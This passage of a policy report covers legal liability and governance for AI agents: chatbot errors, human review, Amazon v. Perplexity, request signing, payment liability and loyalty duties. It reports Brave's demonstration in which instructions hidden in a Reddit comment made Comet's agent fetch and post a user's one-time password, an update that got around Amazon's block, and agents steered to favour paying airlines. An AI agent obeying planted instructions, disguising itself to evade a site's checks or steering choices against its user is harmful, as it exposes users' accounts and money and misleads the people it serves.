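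### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The leading example of a business being held responsible for its chatbot is from Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

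In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another, so a link to the correct policy did not help the airline.

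The clothing shop's agent makes the opposite mistake, denying a right that the customer has. The legal claim is simpler than Moffatt's, because the shop's own terms promise the refund and the customer needn't prove carelessness. But the mistake is harder to notice, because the customer hears only from the agent and may believe it, whereas Moffatt could see that the airline and its chatbot disagreed. The ruling does not bind British courts, or even other Canadian ones, but the CMA takes the same view of who is responsible.

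### How well people check what they approve

Both governments expect people to catch some of an agent's mistakes. The EU does too, through its human-oversight duty for high-risk systems. Britain's CMA wants a human "actively checking" an agent's decisions. Singapore's IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before.

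Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

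These figures do not show how often people approved requests without checking them. Users may have approved 93% of requests because nearly all were fine. Someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong may also supervise it better than someone who clicks "yes" every time.

Researchers can measure uncritical approval only if they know which suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced. Refund staff might do better, because checking a delivery date is easier than reading a mammogram, but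 they would probably spend less time on each case.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's decisions, and how long each review takes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them, but it may also mean that the agent is good. In the clothing shop, 98% of the agent's decisions are right, so a reviewer who approved everything would have nearly the same rejection rate as a careful one. The shop could learn more by secretly giving reviewers 50 decisions it knows are wrong. If they catch only 12, the shop should not rely on their approval.

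Reviewing every request would also defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. Reviewing 10,000 requests a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. Reviewing a random sample would take much less time, but the shop has to choose what to sample. A sample of 50 decisions of all kinds has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, while a sample of 50 refusals has a more than 99% chance, because one refusal in ten is wrong.

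Making one employee responsible for the agent can also lead to unfair blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that blame may fall on someone who approved a system but didn't design it, and who could neither fully inspect it nor easily stop it. The title is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a manager gives a clerk ten seconds to check each refusal, the manager is more to blame for missed errors than the clerk. British consumer law at least puts the fine on the business.

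### Rules for what people see on the screen

A government could also regulate the interface through which people supervise an agent. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They examined 22 agentic systems and identified six design patterns that regulators could use, for example by requiring that users can edit an agent's memory. Such a rule can also force changes to the underlying software, which must store the memory in a form that people can edit.

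For the refund agent, a rule might require the approval screen to show the delivery date, the time limit the agent applied and the shop's current policy. A reviewer who saw "28 days" beside "60 days" would probably notice the mistake. A regulator could check compliance by opening the product, without access to the model. Some companies already design their screens to help reviewers spot problems. Tencent's programming agent explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, and can ask again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious.

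The information on the screen has to be reliable, though. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the delivery date should come from the shop's records rather than the agent's description. More approval screens could also make people less careful, as happened with cookie banners, which many people dismiss without reading. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that letting its programming agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking could reduce the burden on human approvers. A rule about what an approval screen must contain seems more promising than a rule requiring more approvals.

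### What only the model developer can fix

The clothing shop could prevent most of the mistakes in the example by correcting its own documents, calculating deadlines with ordinary software and having staff review refusals. But the model might still treat a customer's complaint that a jacket's zip "came apart the first time I wore it" as a change of mind rather than a fault. Asking customers to choose a reason from a list would help, but the shop could not make the rented model better at understanding complaints. It also could not remove the model's tendency to invent facts or follow instructions hidden in a message, although it could limit the damage.

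The shop also doesn't control when the model changes. If the developer replaces it, an agent that passed every test may behave differently. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a new review, and technology leaders give similar advice in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026). But the shop can only retest if it knows about the change. Neither the framework nor the CMA's guidance requires a developer to tell the shop, so the shop would have to get that promise in a contract, probably from the agent builder rather than the developer.

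Under the CMA's approach, the shop is responsible to its customers even when the fault is in the model. This helps customers, who know the shop but may never have heard of the developer. It puts pressure on the developer only if shops can recover their costs or switch to another model. According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF's March paper calls this a "many hands" problem, with accountability split between model providers, system providers and deployers. A developer is unlikely to change how it trains its models over one shop's £8,000 a month. It might if the same fault affected a thousand shops, but each shop sees only the complaints it receives.

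On data protection, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has gone directly to the developers of AI models. A business that rents a model cannot remove personal information from the data used to train it. By October 2026, ten of the largest developers had made or promised changes to their data protection practices, according to the ICO announcement that Neely describes. The ICO also acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. At the same time, it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

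## Amazon v. Perplexity and the websites that agents visit

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, but Perplexity's customers were asking the agent to shop there. The dispute raises the question of whose permission an agent needs, the user's or the website's. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, on grounds that left most of that question open.

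### What Comet did on Amazon

Comet looks and works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's computer. When someone asks its agent to find a product, the agent takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The agent can also work inside the user's password-protected account and place orders.

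Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, according to the cease-and-desist letter Amazon (2025) sent on 31 October. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to the complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

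Amazon's main grievance was that the agent did not identify itself. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon says the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". A browser sends every website a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. Comet's string named Chrome, even when the agent was in control. The string alone is weak evidence of deception, because Perplexity built Comet on Chrome's open-source code, and other browsers built on that code, such as Brave, send the same text. The update that got past Amazon's barrier is stronger evidence.

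Perplexity replied that users had the right to choose their own AI assistant. It said that users' passwords stayed on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

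Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures, which let people manage several social networks in one place, had logged into Facebook with passwords that users gave it. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. Power Ventures therefore broke the hacking law by continuing after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

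Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco followed the same reasoning on 9 March 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She delayed it for seven days, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Two appeals judges then suspended it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

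At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested by analogy that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent, according to a report on the investor site Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The court held that this means a person, and that the user accesses Amazon with the agent as a tool. In the court's view, Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that under Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in.

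The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said that the agent worsened the shopping experience, but the court thought that users who chose the agent would blame the agent rather than Amazon. Amazon had also offered little evidence of a security risk. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

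Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon could prove that they did, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

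### Whose permission counts

The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, so it did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal. The judges stressed the limits of their decision: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort.

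The Power Ventures rule therefore still applies when an agent company's computers connect to a website. That could affect Meta's assistant Muse, which runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud. If Muse and Comet bought the same kettle for the same shopper, Meta would be at greater legal risk under the hacking law than Perplexity, only because of where the software runs. This gives companies a reason to move their agents onto users' devices. Websites would then find the agents harder to recognise, because the agents' requests would come from the same home internet connections as the shoppers' requests.

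Amazon can also use its contract with its customers, because the court said in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. An earlier case suggests how effective such terms can be. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not break the hacking law, but the district court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon's customers have also agreed to its terms, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, asks what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity escapes liability. Amazon is unlikely to sue thousands of its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts.

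Legislators could settle the question, as they have in other industries, though in opposite ways. Some food delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking them, and since 2021 California has required the apps to get the restaurant's agreement first. In the EU, banks have had to let licensed companies read a customer's account data since 2018 if the customer consents. A bank may refuse only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and the company must identify itself to the bank every time. Cold food that a restaurant never agreed to deliver can damage its reputation, whereas a bank could use its control of customers' data to keep rivals out. Amazon argues that it resembles the restaurant, and Perplexity in effect argues that Amazon resembles the bank.

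### Safety and competition

A website is often the last party that can stop an agent's mistake. Amazon receives the order before anything leaves the warehouse, and it already records logins, purchases and delivery addresses. If a customer who has bought one kettle in ten years orders 12, Amazon can ask the customer to confirm the order. These records would be more useful if Amazon knew which orders came from agents. It could then see, for example, that customers using one agent returned five times as many products as other shoppers, or suspend an agent that criminals had learned to manipulate.

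In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated that last risk. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet's agent followed the instructions, fetched a one-time password from the user's email and posted it as a reply. An agent logged into a shop could similarly expose the customer's address and order history or spend the customer's money. The shop would have to deal with the complaint, though it had neither chosen nor tested the agent.

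Amazon made a similar case when it blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026. It said that Meta had never told it that Muse would access its store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta says that Muse cannot read these details, but Meta's systems could still be storing them.

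But Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. It earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for a prominent place in its search results. An agent that compares 20 televisions and picks the cheapest suitable one gives a seller little reason to advertise. Amazon's complaints about Muse went beyond security. According to Constantin, it told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages.

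Amazon also offers its own shopping agents. In May 2026 it put an AI assistant into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Its "Buy For Me" feature buys goods from other companies' websites, and CNBC reported in January 2026 that small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had already blocked software from OpenAI, Google and Meta that reads its pages, including the tool ChatGPT uses to look up live information for a user. A shopper who wants an agent to compare prices across all shops, including Amazon, may find that only Amazon's agent can do it.

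These interests don't invalidate the security concerns, since a small shop with no advertising business would also want to know when software is logging into its customers' accounts. Most shops can turn agents away without harming competition much, because customers can go elsewhere, including to shops that welcome agents. But Amazon is so large that an agent is much less useful if Amazon excludes it.

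Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but an agent that does so is easy to block, as Perplexity knew when it declined to use a distinctive user-agent string. A law could require agents to identify themselves while allowing the largest platforms to exclude an identified agent only for a stated security reason. Under such a law, Amazon could probably block Muse for storing passwords unsafely, if Muse really did so, but not for skipping the personalised recommendations. A regulator would have to judge whether each security reason was genuine, even though Amazon knows far more about its own security than any regulator does.

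### License plates and activity logs

The idea of marking agents is older than this dispute. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a July 2024 essay in *The Atlantic*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed labelling the internet traffic that agents generate, something like license plates for cars. A license plate lets the authorities trace a car's owner after an accident without telling other drivers who is at the wheel.

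Earlier that year, Chan, Ezell and colleagues had proposed three related measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which agent and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring catches suspicious behaviour as it happens. Activity logs record what the agent did, so people can investigate afterwards.

The order for 12 kettles shows why the measures work better together. Amazon's records contain the order but not the customer's conversation with the agent. Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and send the instructions, so Perplexity could log both. If each shopping session carried an identifier, the two companies could match their records and check whether the customer had asked for 12 kettles or the agent had misread "1–2". Without the identifier, Amazon might not know that an agent was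 involved, and the customer would have to persuade Amazon that the order was a mistake.

When someone runs an agent on a home computer with an open-weight model, there may be no company in Perplexity's position. Chan and colleagues suggest that firms supplying computing power or online tools could provide some visibility into the agent's activity instead. Like the participants in CSET's workshop, they warn that logs of this activity threaten privacy. They also warn that power would be concentrated in the few large firms holding most of the logs.

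### How an agent signs a request

A user-agent string is a poor way to identify software because anyone can write anything in it. A fraudster's software can identify itself as ChatGPT as easily as Comet identified itself as Chrome. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google proposed a standard called Web Bot Auth that uses a cryptographic signature instead, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took it up in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, and Amazon's cloud business offers the method to customers who build agents.

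Suppose a company called Acme runs an agent that visits a shop:

1. Acme creates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website. No authority issues the credential, so Acme's identity is simply its web domain.
2. Before each request, Acme's software assembles a short text. It contains the shop's domain, the address of Acme's key directory, the key's identifier, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a label showing that the signature is for this purpose. It can also include a random number to be used only once.
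3. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of what it covers.
4. The shop fetches Acme's public key, or uses a saved copy. It rebuilds the text from the request it has received and checks that the signature matches, that it has not expired and that it names this shop. If there is a random number, the shop checks that it has not seen the number before.
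5. The shop applies its own rules for Acme. It might let the agent search and fill a basket, for example, but ask the customer to confirm the order.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check. A fraudster cannot reuse a signature sent to another shop, because it is valid only for that shop's domain. But the signature need not cover the page requested or the contents of an order. Someone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired, unless Acme signed more of the request or the shop checked that the random number had not been used before.

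This scheme is harder to apply to Comet than to an agent in a data centre. If Perplexity put its private key inside a browser that anyone can download, someone could extract the key and sign requests from other software. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers, which the agent already contacts as it works, and create the signatures there. The browser would attach a signature only when the agent acts, so Amazon could tell the agent's requests from the user's within a single visit.

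A valid signature shows which company is behind an agent, but not whether the company is honest. A fraudster can register a domain for about $10 and sign requests with it. The signature also doesn't show which customer the agent is acting for or what that customer approved. Payment firms are trying to prove both with separate credentials. Shops therefore need to know which companies to trust, and most will rely on somebody else's list. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, already keeps one. An agent builder that Cloudflare left out could lose access to thousands of shops, and the competition problem would then recur with Cloudflare as the gatekeeper.

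The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could make such lists less dependent on one company, but its early work concentrated on agents that organisations run in their own systems, not on unknown agents that visit an online shop. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. The paper created no requirements. It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards can identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a responsible person. One of these standards is OAuth, which lets software use part of an account without having the password. OAuth could address Amazon's complaint about stored login details, but only if Amazon chose to offer it to agents.

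### Agents that do not identify themselves

Someone who uses an agent to test stolen card numbers or buy up concert tickets will not sign the agent's requests. Signatures help a shop deal with these users only indirectly, by letting it set aside the agents it recognises and examine the remaining traffic more closely, though that traffic includes all of its human customers.

A shop could refuse all agents that do not identify themselves, but it would first have to detect them. Suppose a shop has a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from unidentified agents, and its software detects 90% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits. It would block 18,000 agent visits and 9,800 human visits, so about a third of the blocked visits would be human. People who use screen readers, privacy tools or unusual browsers would probably be blocked more often, because their visits look less typical.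 The 2,000 agent visits that got through would include those from the most determined fraudsters, who have the strongest reason to make their agents imitate people.

Refusal would also hurt honest users of unsigned agents. A blind shopper might depend on a small open-source agent whose makers have never set up a key. A researcher might send software to check whether a shop charges different customers different prices, and identifying the software would spoil the test. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which makes the related argument that liability would discourage journalism and research.

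A shop can reduce these drawbacks by checking actions instead of visitors. It could let any visitor read its public pages, but ask for confirmation before an unsigned visitor places a large order or changes a delivery address. This would also protect customers from human thieves. But the confirmation request has to reach the customer, not the agent. A code sent by email would not have stopped the attack that Brave demonstrated, because the agent could read the inbox.

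## Payments by agents and who bears the loss

Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, a customer who lets an AI agent use an account is responsible for the agent's mistakes, even if it misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority. The bank treats the agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". The customer must monitor the agent, and the bank accepts no duty to check whether it had permission. The terms cover card numbers as well as passwords, so they could apply when an agent pays on an airline's website. JPMorgan's separate account and card agreements prevail if they directly conflict with these terms.

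JPMorgan also tries to keep agents out. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Customers can still share their data through open-banking providers, which don't need the customer's password. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi has a similar policy, and Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. By late November all three banks had warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

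Regulators disagree about whether to step in. Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to address them, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank's contract can't take away rights that federal payment law gives its customers, so who bears a loss depends heavily on what those rights are.

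### A $900 flight on a debit card

Suppose a customer gives an agent her debit card and asks it to book a flight to Boston for no more than $200. The agent buys a ticket for $900.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most electronic payments from bank accounts. It protects customers against an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer", which someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and from which the customer receives no benefit. A customer whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she tells it later. But if she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the caps do not cover later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, does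 not raise these limits.

The $900 purchase may not count as unauthorised, even though the customer had set a limit of $200. The Act's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If she lent the card to her brother to buy a $200 flight and he bought one for $900, she would have to pay.

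The cardholder would probably still bear the loss even though the agent is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only her tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's browser under the hacking law, she made the payment herself. If the company running the agent made the payment, she gave that company access to her card. She also received a ticket, so the bank can argue that she benefited. Her case would be much stronger if she had never given the agent a means of payment and it had found her card number in an old email.

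The result may change if a malicious web page caused the purchase. Suppose a fake airline's site contains hidden instructions that cause the agent to pay $900 for a ticket that doesn't exist. She probably still bears the loss, because the agent paid with the card she gave it. If the fake airline then uses the card number for a second charge of $2,000, she has a good argument that it is unauthorised, because the commentary covers thieves who obtain a customer's means of access by fraud. JPMorgan's terms make customers responsible for what anyone does with details that an agent passes on. That conflicts with the Act if the second charge is unauthorised, and the agreement's limits on liability apply only as far as the law permits.

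The customer's position is weakest if her instruction was vague. If she wrote only "get me to Boston on Friday" and the last seat cost $900, the agent did what she asked. She might have preferred a bus, but she had given the agent authority to buy the ticket.

### The same flight on a credit card

Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Its definition of unauthorised use is less generous to cardholders in one respect, because it excludes use by anyone with apparent authority, as well as actual or implied authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the person had permission. An airline that receives a valid card number from an agent the cardholder set up has little reason to doubt that the agent has permission. Under the commentary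 on the Act, cardholders are also liable when someone they gave the card to spends more than they allowed. So if the agent simply erred, she owes the $900.

A credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if she authorised the payment, so she could dispute the charge from the fake airline. She normally has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the card issuer. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and if no ticket exists, the issuer should cancel the charge. If she paid by debit card, the money has already left her account, and a refund would depend on the bank's or card network's own rules.

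| What went wrong | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the $200 limit | The customer probably bears the loss | The customer probably bears the loss |
| A fake airline deceived the agent | The customer probably bears the first $900, but later charges by the thief are probably capped | The customer can dispute the charge because no ticket exists |
| The instruction was vague | The customer bears the loss | The customer bears the loss |

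These interpretations rely on rules written for people who lend each other cards, and courts may read the rules differently. Financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Disputes with JPMorgan's customers may produce few public rulings, because the agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 60 days. Customers can still use small claims courts, which would hear a $900 dispute.

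Under British law, liability depends instead on whether the customer consented to the payment in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 normally limit her loss to £35, but she bears all of it if she was grossly negligent with her password. The regulations contain no express exception for people she gave access to, so a dispute might depend on whether giving a password to an agent is gross negligence. Many online payments also require her to confirm the amount on her phone, which would let her catch the expensive ticket. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, though it is unclear whether this covers a customer whose agent was tricked. The EU's rules on consent and negligence are similar, with a €50 limit. Its product liability directive would not help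 with either ticket, because it does not cover lost money.

### How a signed mandate works

In most of these disputes, the bank cannot see what the customer told the agent. Payment and technology companies are trying to solve this with mandates, which are signed digital records of what a customer approved. Mandates cover the customer and the purchase, whereas the signed requests that agents send to websites show which company is behind an agent.

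Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. In that first version, a purchase with the customer present works like this:

1. The customer asks for a flight to Boston for up to $200, and the agent searches for one.
2. The airline sends the agent a "cart" containing the exact flight, the price and the payment details. The airline signs it, which commits the airline to those terms.
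3. The customer's phone or computer shows her the cart. If she approves, her device signs it with a private key, and the result is a cart mandate.
4. The agent sends the airline the mandate and the means of payment. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
5. The companies check the signatures and that the charge matches the approved cart. If there is a dispute later, they can use the mandates as evidence.

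If the customer wants the agent to buy the ticket while she sleeps, she first signs an intent mandate that sets out her conditions, such as the route, a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without asking her again, although the airline can still require her to confirm the purchase.

Of the three disputes, AP2 can settle the one about the agent's mistake. If the customer signed a limit of $200, a company that checks the mandate can refuse payment for a $900 cart. If she signed the $900 cart herself, the record shows it, and she will find it hard to contest the payment, even if she pressed "approve" without reading.

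A mandate only partly settles the other two disputes. A fake airline could offer a ticket for $190, which is within the customer's limit. The mandate would prove that the customer agreed to pay but not that the airline existed, though it might help investigators identify who signed the cart. In the case of the vague instruction, a mandate can record the words "get me to Boston on Friday" exactly without showing whether the customer would have paid $900. Requiring every mandate to include a maximum price would do more to prevent this dispute than any signature would.

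A mandate also does not change who bears the loss. If the $900 payment went through despite her signed limit, the mandate would prove that the agent disobeyed her, but she could still bear the loss because she had given the agent access to her card. The mandate is most useful if software checks it before the payment, or if a law or a card network's rules entitle her to a refund when the payment exceeds her limit.

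### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can work exactly as its maker intended, without being incompetent or deceived, and still not serve the customer. Suppose two flights suit her, one for $160 and one for $195. The airline with the more expensive flight pays the agent's company $10 per booking, and the agent chooses that flight. The ticket is real, costs less than $200 and matches the mandate. The customer has lost $35 and will probably never know, so no dispute arises. Over a million such bookings, customers would lose $35 million and the company would earn $10 million.

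Noam Kolt, one of the three researchers who examined how the EU AI Act treats agents, analyses this kind of problem in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt uses principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study what happens when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them, as a house seller relies on an estate agent. Kolt identifies three difficulties that also arise with AI agents:

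- Hidden information: the agent knows things the principal does not. The customer sees one ticket, while the agent may have compared 40.
- Discretion: the principal cannot give instructions for every situation, so the agent must make some choices itself. An agent that asked about every choice would save her no time.
- Loyalty: the agent may put other interests before the principal's. In the law of agency, a human travel agent who secretly took the $10 would normally have to hand it over to the customer.

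People usually deal with these difficulties by paying the agent for good results, monitoring it and punishing disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on AI agents, which make enormous numbers of decisions very quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. A bonus does not motivate software as it does an estate agent, and nobody can sue the software. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' actions more visible, assign liability for those actions and take account of people other than the user.

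Unlike a human agent, the software has no commission to gain, but the company behind it does. Payments, audits and fines still influence companies. These conventional methods may therefore work on the company, despite Kolt's doubts about using them on the software, as long as someone can detect what the company has done.

A Stanford policy brief from August 2026 discusses how developers and deployers could steer agents against their users. A developer could train a model to favour certain products, and this preference would be hard to find in the model's parameters. A deployer could add a hidden instruction to favour one airline this week and another the next. Such an instruction leaves a written record, so an investigator with access to it could find the steering more easily.

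Banks have both financial and security reasons to block outside agents. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. Moving $10,000 from an account that pays 0.5% to one that pays 3.5% would earn a customer $300 more a year, mostly at the bank's expense. On security, Hong describes a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three open-source agents to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. But a bank that blocks every outside agent also keeps out the ones that would serve its customers well.

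### Disclosure and a duty of loyalty

The mildest remedy for steering is to make companies disclose it. The customer's agent could tell her that it earns $10 from one airline. This would help if the agent also showed her the $160 flight, because she could then compare the two flights. A general notice that "we may receive commission" would give her almost no information.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company whose AI agent discloses a conflict of interest might think the notice has dealt with the problem, even if disclosure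 doesn't make the agent itself exaggerate more. Customers also seem likely to discount the agent's advice too little, as people did in the study.

A duty of loyalty would go further by forbidding the company to put its own interests before the user's. US investment advisers already have such a duty. In the flight example, the agent would have to choose the $160 ticket unless the more expensive one was better for the user. The duty should apply to agents that present themselves as working for the user, but not to an airline's own sales agent, because people don't expect it to recommend a rival.

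A single customer could rarely prove a breach, since she doesn't see the other flights. A regulator could test for one by sending the agent thousands of identical requests, half of them with the commission switched off, and comparing its choices. The builder of a hiring agent could run a similar test with paired CVs. The regulator would need the company's cooperation, or a legal power to demand it. The test would also have to allow for legitimate preferences, such as a customer's habit of paying more to avoid a 6 a.m. departure.

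### Loss caps, refunds and warnings

When an agent's purchase exceeds the customer's limit, a loss cap would be more useful than a duty of loyalty. Suppose one agent purchase in 1,000 exceeds the limit and costs $700 more than it should, so that the average loss is 70 cents per purchase. If the customer spent two minutes checking each purchase and valued her time at $20 an hour, each check would cost about 67 cents, almost as much as the average loss. Software that refused any charge above her limit would cost a tiny fraction of that. The company that builds the agent or the wallet is therefore the least-cost avoider, but under current law the customer bears the loss.

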